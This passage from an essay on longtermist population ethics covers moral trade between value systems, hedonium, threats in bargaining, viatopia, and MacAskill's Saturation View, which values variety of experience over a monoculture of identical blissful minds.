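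Two linear views are harder to reconcile, because each favors using all the galaxies in its own way. Suppose hedonists and people who value only wisdom each control half of the resources. If they split the universe and each side sees nothing of value in the other's half, the future scores about 0.5 on both views. That only just counts as mostly great, and any waste would take it below the threshold. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the more general point that if the best use of resources is far better than the rest, a divided universe could achieve anything from almost none to all of the possible value, depending on how much of it is controlled by people pursuing the best use.

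The two sides might do better than splitting the universe if they filled it with a "hybrid good", such as beings who are both very blissful and very wise. If these beings produced 80% as much pleasure as hedonium and 80% as much wisdom as the best minds designed for wisdom, both sides would score 0.8 instead of 0.5. But each side gains only if the hybrid is more than half as good, on its own view, as its preferred design. If hedonium produces 1,000 times as much pleasure as any mind capable of wisdom, no hybrid can meet that condition. Even a perfect hybrid can only double what each side gets from the split. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, makes this point and adds that a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal on 100 different views at once.

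Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who want to worship different gods. Each could make a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other. Two hedonists with rival designs for hedonium are in much the same position, since they want the same matter for incompatible purposes.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor are more hopeful about trades in which people hold some value in common. Imagine a million people who each own a galaxy and would most like to fill it with simulations of themselves. They also all value one other thing a thousandth as much, which might be hedonium or flourishing civilisations. Acting alone, each chooses the simulations. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain. Linear preferences help here. But each person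 would do better still by keeping their own simulations while the others switch, and Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think taxation is currently the most promising way to prevent that. The group also has to agree on the shared good. Humans might choose happy human-like societies even if other minds could experience far more joy from the same resources.

People with the correct linear view might have only a small share of the universe to bargain with. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. So if 1% of people were altruists, they would make up about 10% of those with linear preferences, who are the people competing for distant galaxies. Only some of those altruists would be hedonists, and fewer still would also have the right account of pleasure.

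### Threats and other obstacles

Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he hands over resources. A hedonist is an obvious target, since anyone able to build dolorium could threaten to do so. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice in it.

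Forethought calculates how much value the future would lose if people used 1% of all resources to carry out threats. If bad things count as much as good things, even the worst threats reduce the future's value by only two percentage points, one for the good that those resources could have produced and one for the harm. If bad things count 100 times as much, the future's value is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction. MacAskill's draft estimate is that bad things deserve 4 to 10 times the weight of good ones, which would give a value between 0.95 and 0.89. People with the correct values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if no one carries out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked into threats in depth. There is little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make them more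 likely.

If people carry out even a small but meaningful number of threats, trade probably leads to a mostly-great future only on bounded views that use joint summing and don't weigh bads very heavily. On linear views the outcome is uncertain at best. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if society can prevent threats, trade falls short only on linear views. That seems too optimistic about bounded views that use separate summing. On those views one star system's worth of suffering can spoil a universe, and suffering can have causes other than threats.

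Trade also can't happen if a few people hold all the power and none of them has the right values. Even if power is widely spread, a majority could ban something that it has no use for but a minority values highly. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the criminalisation of psychedelic drugs, and hedonium could easily be banned too. People bargaining today might settle for a comfortable life and give away the distant galaxies, but once they are enormously rich, their remaining preferences may be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy. Extinction, or an early decision that nobody can reverse, would end the bargaining.

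In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the future's expected value, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. He raised his estimate to around 10% because of the arguments for convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. These figures are judgements, not the output of a model. They are averages over very different futures, so an estimate of 10% doesn't mean the likely outcome is a future worth 10% of the best.

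### Aiming for viatopia

MacAskill and Moorhouse would disagree with a hedonist who expected no convergence and concluded that the only way to get hedonium was to take power. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold might raise the value of the future by one part in a million. If people do tend to converge under good conditions, MacAskill and Moorhouse think someone could achieve more by devoting their life to improving those conditions. They recommend acting mainly on the assumption that convergence is possible, partly because there is more to gain if it is.

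This fits MacAskill's preference for viatopia over any finished ideal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares humanity to lost adventurers who don't know where they should end up but know they should get to higher ground and look around. He points out that past generations were often confident about their utopias, many of which now look dystopian. He also rejects the opposite approach of fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, which the writer Kevin Kelly calls protopianism, because superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and people will need a way to prioritise among them.

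A viatopia would have things that are useful whatever people end up wanting, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to trade and avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures open and help people reflect on their values. A hedonist has good reason to support this, because filling the galaxies with the wrong kind of hedonium could waste most of the galaxies' potential value. But a viatopia has to be on track for a near-best future, and people may never agree on what that is. If two groups with linear views end up wanting incompatible things, no society can be on track for a future that both would call near-best.

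In the April 2026 discussion on the EA Forum, a reader who leans towards hedonistic utilitarianism questioned whether society should aim at a narrow target. *Convergence and Compromise* compares reaching a mostly-great future to sailing to a small, distant island. The reader preferred to see society as a ship already moving through better and worse waters. He argued that, since the series suggests we will probably miss the island, it may be wiser to improve the ship and head for waters that are very good, easier to reach and hard to drift out of.

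Moorhouse agreed that the island analogy is misleading in some ways, since life on the ship matters too and futures may not divide neatly into successes and failures. He also thought it fairly plausible that maximising the chance of a great future could be a mistake, for example if it meant concentrating power and hoping that whoever held it chose well. But he described aiming for great futures as a rule of thumb for finding the actions with the highest expected value, and said that even those actions aren't always right. He hoped that both approaches would lead to similar actions in practice, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power.

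The reader answered with the philosopher Gerald Gaus's point that the nearest good state may lie in the opposite direction from the best one. Hedonium could be an example. Making human societies steadily freer, happier and more varied might lead to a wonderful future that nobody would want to dismantle, but a linear hedonist would have to regard that future as an obstacle to hedonium.

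## The 2026 argument against a universe of identical blissful minds

A linear hedonist decides what to do with each galaxy separately, and so ends up filling them all with hedonium. MacAskill now thinks this overlooks how alike the galaxies would be. In Forethought's *The Saturation View*, an April 2026 draft that came out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, he lists a universe tiled with hedonium as one of four implications of the total view that he finds very unintuitive. He calls it the monoculture problem, where a monoculture is a future made almost entirely of identical copies of one life or experience. Philosophers have written very little about this problem, though they have written a great deal about the other three.

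### Variety and Homogeneity

MacAskill compares two worlds, Variety and Homogeneity. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives and differ enormously in their bodies, personalities, interests and accomplishments. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives the same life. MacAskill thinks Variety is better. Forethought's short summary of the theory compares Homogeneity to a song with only one note.

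Standard theories instead rank Homogeneity higher. It has more wellbeing in total and on average, and it is perfectly equal. This ranking follows from two principles that nearly all of these theories accept. Under Pareto, one world is better than another with the same people if everyone is at least as well off in it and someone is better off. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing.

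Suppose Variety contains just three people, with wellbeing of 8, 9 and 10. Raising the first two to 10, while leaving all three otherwise as different from each other as before, is an improvement by Pareto. Homogeneity consists of three copies at 10, so by Anonymity it is exactly as good as the improved world, and therefore better than Variety.

Anyone who prefers Variety has to reject some part of the proof. MacAskill restricts both principles to comparisons in which the kinds of life stay the same. The first step still holds, because the three people get happier without becoming more alike. The second step fails, because three different lives at 10 are now better than three copies at 10. Unrestricted Pareto also fails, because the world could be worse if the same three people lived as copies rather than as themselves, even though none of them would be worse off.

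### Reasons to value variety

MacAskill's first argument is a thought experiment about a moment of falling in love, or of creative insight, more wonderful than anything anyone has felt so far. This moment never happens, because a different one would be very slightly better and take the same resources, so the universe repeats the better one almost endlessly. This feels like a tremendous loss to MacAskill. Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz had a related thought about why a perfect God would create many kinds of creature instead of only the best kind.

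He also appeals to what people want for themselves. Given an extraordinarily long life, most of us would choose many different wonderful experiences over the single best one repeated forever, even if guaranteed never to feel bored. C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare proposed judging an outcome by how good it would be for you to live through every life in it. If that test is even roughly right, wanting variety within a life is a reason to want it across lives.

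A third argument is an analogy with art and achievement. Michelangelo's *David* seems to have a value that its replicas lack, and reaching the South Pole for the first time seems a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. Perhaps an experience also has a value that its repetitions lack. MacAskill's last argument is that valuing variety helps with the other problems with the total view.

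The intuition has two obvious alternative explanations. Variety helps people explore and learn, so we may be mistaking something useful for something good in itself. A varied future is also a sensible hedge, because we don't know what is valuable. MacAskill accepts both points but says Homogeneity still seems worse to him after allowing for them, which won't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree. The long-life case is a better test because it explicitly rules out boredom, although it is hard to know whether people who imagine endless repetition leave the boredom out.

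### How the theory values a world

The Saturation View sorts experiences into types by their character: whether they are joyful or awestruck, visual or auditory, simple or complex, and what they are about. How good an experience is doesn't form part of its type. The types make up a landscape in which similar ones lie close together. Each experience adds intensity, in proportion to its wellbeing, at its own location and to a lesser extent nearby. A concave "saturation function" then converts intensity into illumination, so each extra unit of intensity adds less than the one before, and illumination never exceeds a fixed limit. The value of a world is its total positive illumination minus its total negative illumination:

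V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds.

Here s ranges over the landscape, I⁺ and I⁻ are the intensities of good and bad experiences at s, φ is the saturation function, and C(s) is the most value that s can contribute. MacAskill pictures a colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps, where a monoculture makes one patch extremely bright and leaves the rest dark.

His toy model has nine types in a three-by-three grid. The central type can have only very low wellbeing, and the eight around it have higher wellbeing. A high-welfare experience spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and every adjacent cell, including diagonals. The model uses φ(x) = x/(x + 1), which stays below 1 however large x gets. A type in the middle of one side reaches six cells, so the value of its copies stays below 6 however many exist. A corner type reaches four cells, so the value of its copies stays below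 4. A world with all eight high-welfare types reaches every cell, and its value can approach 9.

The table compares a monoculture of one side type with an even spread over the eight high-welfare types. The figures are new calculations from the model's rules, except for the limits in the last row.

| Total welfare | One side type | Even spread over eight types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 4.62 | 6.04 |
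| 90 | 5.63 | 8.09 |
| Unlimited | below 6 | below 9 |

When there is little welfare, variety hardly matters, and the theory closely resembles the total view. When there is more, variety matters so much that twenty units of welfare spread over eight types are worth more than any amount of a single type.

A monoculture in this model can still reach two thirds of the maximum, but only because the grid has just nine cells. MacAskill thinks a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, with each experience lighting a tiny part of it. A monoculture would then be worth almost nothing compared with a fully lit grid.

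He also suggests that value should grow almost in proportion to welfare until there are a very large number of near-duplicates. If saturation took more copies than the reachable universe could hold, the theory would rank our options just as the total view does, and a hedonist would still want hedonium everywhere. In one of MacAskill's illustrations, it takes 10^36 replicas to get halfway to the limit. That is 10^14 copies for each of 10^22 stars, which doesn't seem many for minds designed to use few resources and run for billions of years. With numbers like these, a hedonium universe would saturate its patch, but they are only illustrative, and the theory is compatible with much larger ones.

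The limit on value helps with the total view's other problems. One is the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any utopia there is a better world of enormously many lives barely worth living. MacAskill blocks it by assuming that barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the landscape. He argues that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't come in barely good forms, and that the assumption gives the right answer. But if the theory counts experiences instead of whole lives, as he prefers, a huge population whose intense joys only just outweigh their intense suffering could still be better than a utopia, a version of the conclusion he doesn't find repugnant.

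The limit also rules out the most fanatical gambles. If a gamble has probability p of success and otherwise yields nothing of value, a guaranteed outcome is better whenever p is smaller than that outcome's share of the maximum possible value, however good success would be. But the limit still allows gambles at very long odds. If common-sense utopia had one billionth of the maximum possible value, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of achieving the maximum would be a better bet.

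### Copies still count

A second copy of a blissful mind still has value on this view. In Forethought's follow-up to the first round of comments, MacAskill says that "two bliss-clones" are a lot better than one. He contrasts his theory with the idea that exact duplicates of an experience are just one experience. Nick Bostrom argued against this idea in 2006, under the name Unification. It also appears in Scott Alexander's story *Answer to Job*, in which God says that two people wholly saturated with bliss are just one person.

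Under Unification, an exact copy of an experience adds nothing, but a copy that differs only in the shade of a background object counts as a new experience with full value. Anyone filling the universe with hedonium could therefore keep adding value by giving each mind slightly different scenery. Under the Saturation View, both the exact copy and the altered one add nearly as much as the original at first, but both add less and less as near-duplicates accumulate, so trivial variation doesn't prevent the decline. MacAskill tried basing his theory on Unification but found that its ideal future was a huge number of almost identical lives, which he had wanted to avoid.

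He objects to uniformity, not to hedonism. Since the theory can count experiences alone, a universe of pure pleasure could come close to the maximum if its pleasures were different enough from one another. Its inhabitants would need friends, knowledge or achievements only for the kinds of pleasure that can't exist without them. Most of this universe wouldn't strictly be hedonium, because much of its matter would produce pleasures other than the most efficient one. But a hedonist could still see it as an improved version of the same project.

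### Who is variety good for?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. The universe becomes more varied, but the people who lose out gain nothing from that.

MacAskill replies that the value of variety lies in the overall pattern and doesn't depend on benefiting each person. Strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or the natural environment beyond their effects on people's wellbeing. Many people believe in such value and therefore already reject strict Pareto. Hedonists typically don't, so the comparison gives them no reason to make an exception for variety.

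His other reply returns to choices within a life. If you choose a varied life over your best moment repeated, the version of you who exists next Tuesday could complain about not getting the best moment. MacAskill thinks this complaint overlooks the value of the life as a whole. If the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, as many utilitarians believe, then perhaps a complaint from one person among trillions fails for the same reason. But utilitarians who give those boundaries no deep importance could instead value each moment independently of the others, which leads back to the total view.

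Some readers think Homogeneity is the best possible future. MacAskill says that is fair, and that his theory probably won't move them much. He asks them whether they would want the repetitive life for themselves, and whether they are content with the total view's other implications. Anyone who answers yes to both has little reason to change their mind.

A reader called Vitalik worried that the argument could favor inequality. If a billion people already have similar, moderately good lives, it might be better to give extra resources to one future tycoon, because tycoons are rarer. MacAskill agrees that this can happen, but only if the resources change what the tycoon's life is like, since being better off doesn't by itself make a life a different type. If variety stays the same, inequality is never an improvement. Counting experiences instead of whole lives also avoids a general preference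 for helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones.

Another reader suggested that the monoculture problem might not require a new theory of population ethics. If wellbeing depends partly on relationships, and a relationship with your own clone is worth less than one with somebody different, then the best thing to copy is a community. A universe of upgraded Earths seems much less objectionable than a universe of copies of one blissful mind. This is probably right, but it doesn't answer the case for hedonium, because a hedonist counts only how an experience feels. Copying also remains a problem at the scale of whole communities. On the Saturation View, copies of an upgraded Earth would cover far more of the landscape than copies of a single moment, but the billionth copy would still add less than something new.

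The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* agrees that Variety is better but objects to valuing variety as an end in itself. Drawing on Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill, the essay argues that people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways, which Mill called "experiments in living". Karl Popper argued that we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow, so no theorist can map valuable experiences in advance. The institute also points out that MacAskill fits his map to his own moral intuitions. He admits this, and says that for now the types and distances are best thought of as mathematical structures that produce the theory he wants.

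This is a serious criticism of the map, because how much of the map hedonium covers depends entirely on which pleasures count as similar. But it doesn't fully explain why variety matters. Humboldt and Mill give a civilisation good reason to keep experimenting while it has something to learn, but they don't explain what would be wrong with copying the best life if the experiments ever ended. The Cosmos Institute would presumably answer that the experiments never end, whereas MacAskill's comparison is about what would be better if they did.

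### Distant lives and a universe that already has everything

If near-duplicates count for less, the value of creating a life can depend on lives it will never affect, including those of ancient Egyptians or distant aliens. MacAskill accepts this as part of valuing variety, because a world is varied only if its members differ. He thinks the consequences are mild, because the values of two populations add up if they light separate parts of the landscape, and each experience lights so little that most small populations won't overlap. If someone had already made trillions of perfect replicas of Egyptian society, it would seem natural to prefer creating something new.

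These replies work less well if the universe is crowded. If aliens have already produced far more of every kind of experience than we ever could, value would grow almost exactly in proportion to whatever we added, just as it does with a ceiling on the total value of the universe. If every cell in the toy model already has an intensity of 10,000 and we add 90 units of welfare, spreading them over eight types is better than putting them all into one side type by less than 0.04%. If that type yielded even 0.1% more pleasure from the same resources, it would be better to put everything into it. So in a crowded enough universe, a hedonist who accepted the Saturation View could still have reason to fill our galaxies with copies of one experience. MacAskill doesn't discuss this case, but the conclusion follows from his premises.

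The problem is worse in an infinite universe. If it contains infinitely many good experiences of every type, each type already contributes all the value it can, and nothing we do can add more. MacAskill grants that we may well live in such a universe. One option is to accept this result, but he leans towards measuring intensity with the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinitely large and infinitely small numbers, so that another good experience always adds an infinitesimal amount of value.

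One drawback of the hyperreals is that some comparisons depend on an arbitrary mathematical choice. MacAskill says the theory confines this problem to infinitesimal differences and leaves the main ranking of worlds unaffected. But in a fully saturated universe, we can make only infinitesimal differences, so every decision we face, including whether to build hedonium, could depend on that arbitrary choice.

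### Cheap suffering

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his theory is how it treats very bad worlds. If suffering saturates as happiness does, then once there is enough suffering of one kind, adding a vast amount more can be worthwhile for the sake of one barely good life. He calls this the "cheap suffering" problem. The same difficulty made him and Moorhouse doubt that there is a limit to how bad suffering can make a world. In the toy model, an unlimited amount of identical torture of one side type subtracts less than 6, so 20 units of varied happiness, worth 6.04, would outweigh it.

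The alternative is to let suffering add up without limit. As on other views that bound value above but not below, a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome could then dominate every decision, which brings back the fanaticism the theory was supposed to avoid.

MacAskill replies that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get has a similar problem if we maximise expected value. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or already contains an enormous amount of suffering. You can either do nothing or do something that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. With a limit on badness, the trillion lives might add so little badness that you should choose this over doing nothing. He would make the limit astronomically large and have suffering add up almost linearly until there are astronomical numbers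 of near-copies, so that the problem arises only in extreme cases, such as a universe full of malfunctioning hedonium.

Readers also questioned whether varied torture is worse than the same torture repeated. MacAskill weakly thinks it is, but he says the theory could treat all suffering as a single type, which would make them equally bad. That wouldn't solve the problem of additional suffering counting for too little. If the badness of that single type still had a limit, enough suffering of any one kind would bring the total close to it, and suffering of every other kind would then add little.

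### What changes for "Better Futures"

MacAskill thinks that if the Saturation View is even approximately right, eutopia is a very narrow target. He connects this with *Value is Fragile*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience", so the future loses nearly all its value because one human value is missing. Katja Grace, another AI researcher, replied that it doesn't seem so hard to specify something much better than this.

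Grace could be right about that and the future could still fall far short. A civilisation of joyful and highly diverse people, all with recognisably human origins, would achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if most of the landscape consists of experiences that only AI systems or alien-like minds could have. How low it would score in the series' terms is less clear, because the series compares futures with the best feasible one, not with one that realises the whole landscape. If even the 99.99th-percentile future realises only a small part of the landscape, a diverse human civilisation could still score quite well.

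The other consequence MacAskill draws concerns people who pursue their own good. Suppose future beings each try to live the best life they can, and all discover that the same life is best. Each has good reason to choose it, but together they produce a monoculture that none of them intended. If they also value variety, they might all prefer an agreement under which different groups live in very different ways. Each would give up a little of their own wellbeing for a benefit that everyone shares. That makes variety a moral public good, and as with other public goods, people acting alone would probably produce too little of it.
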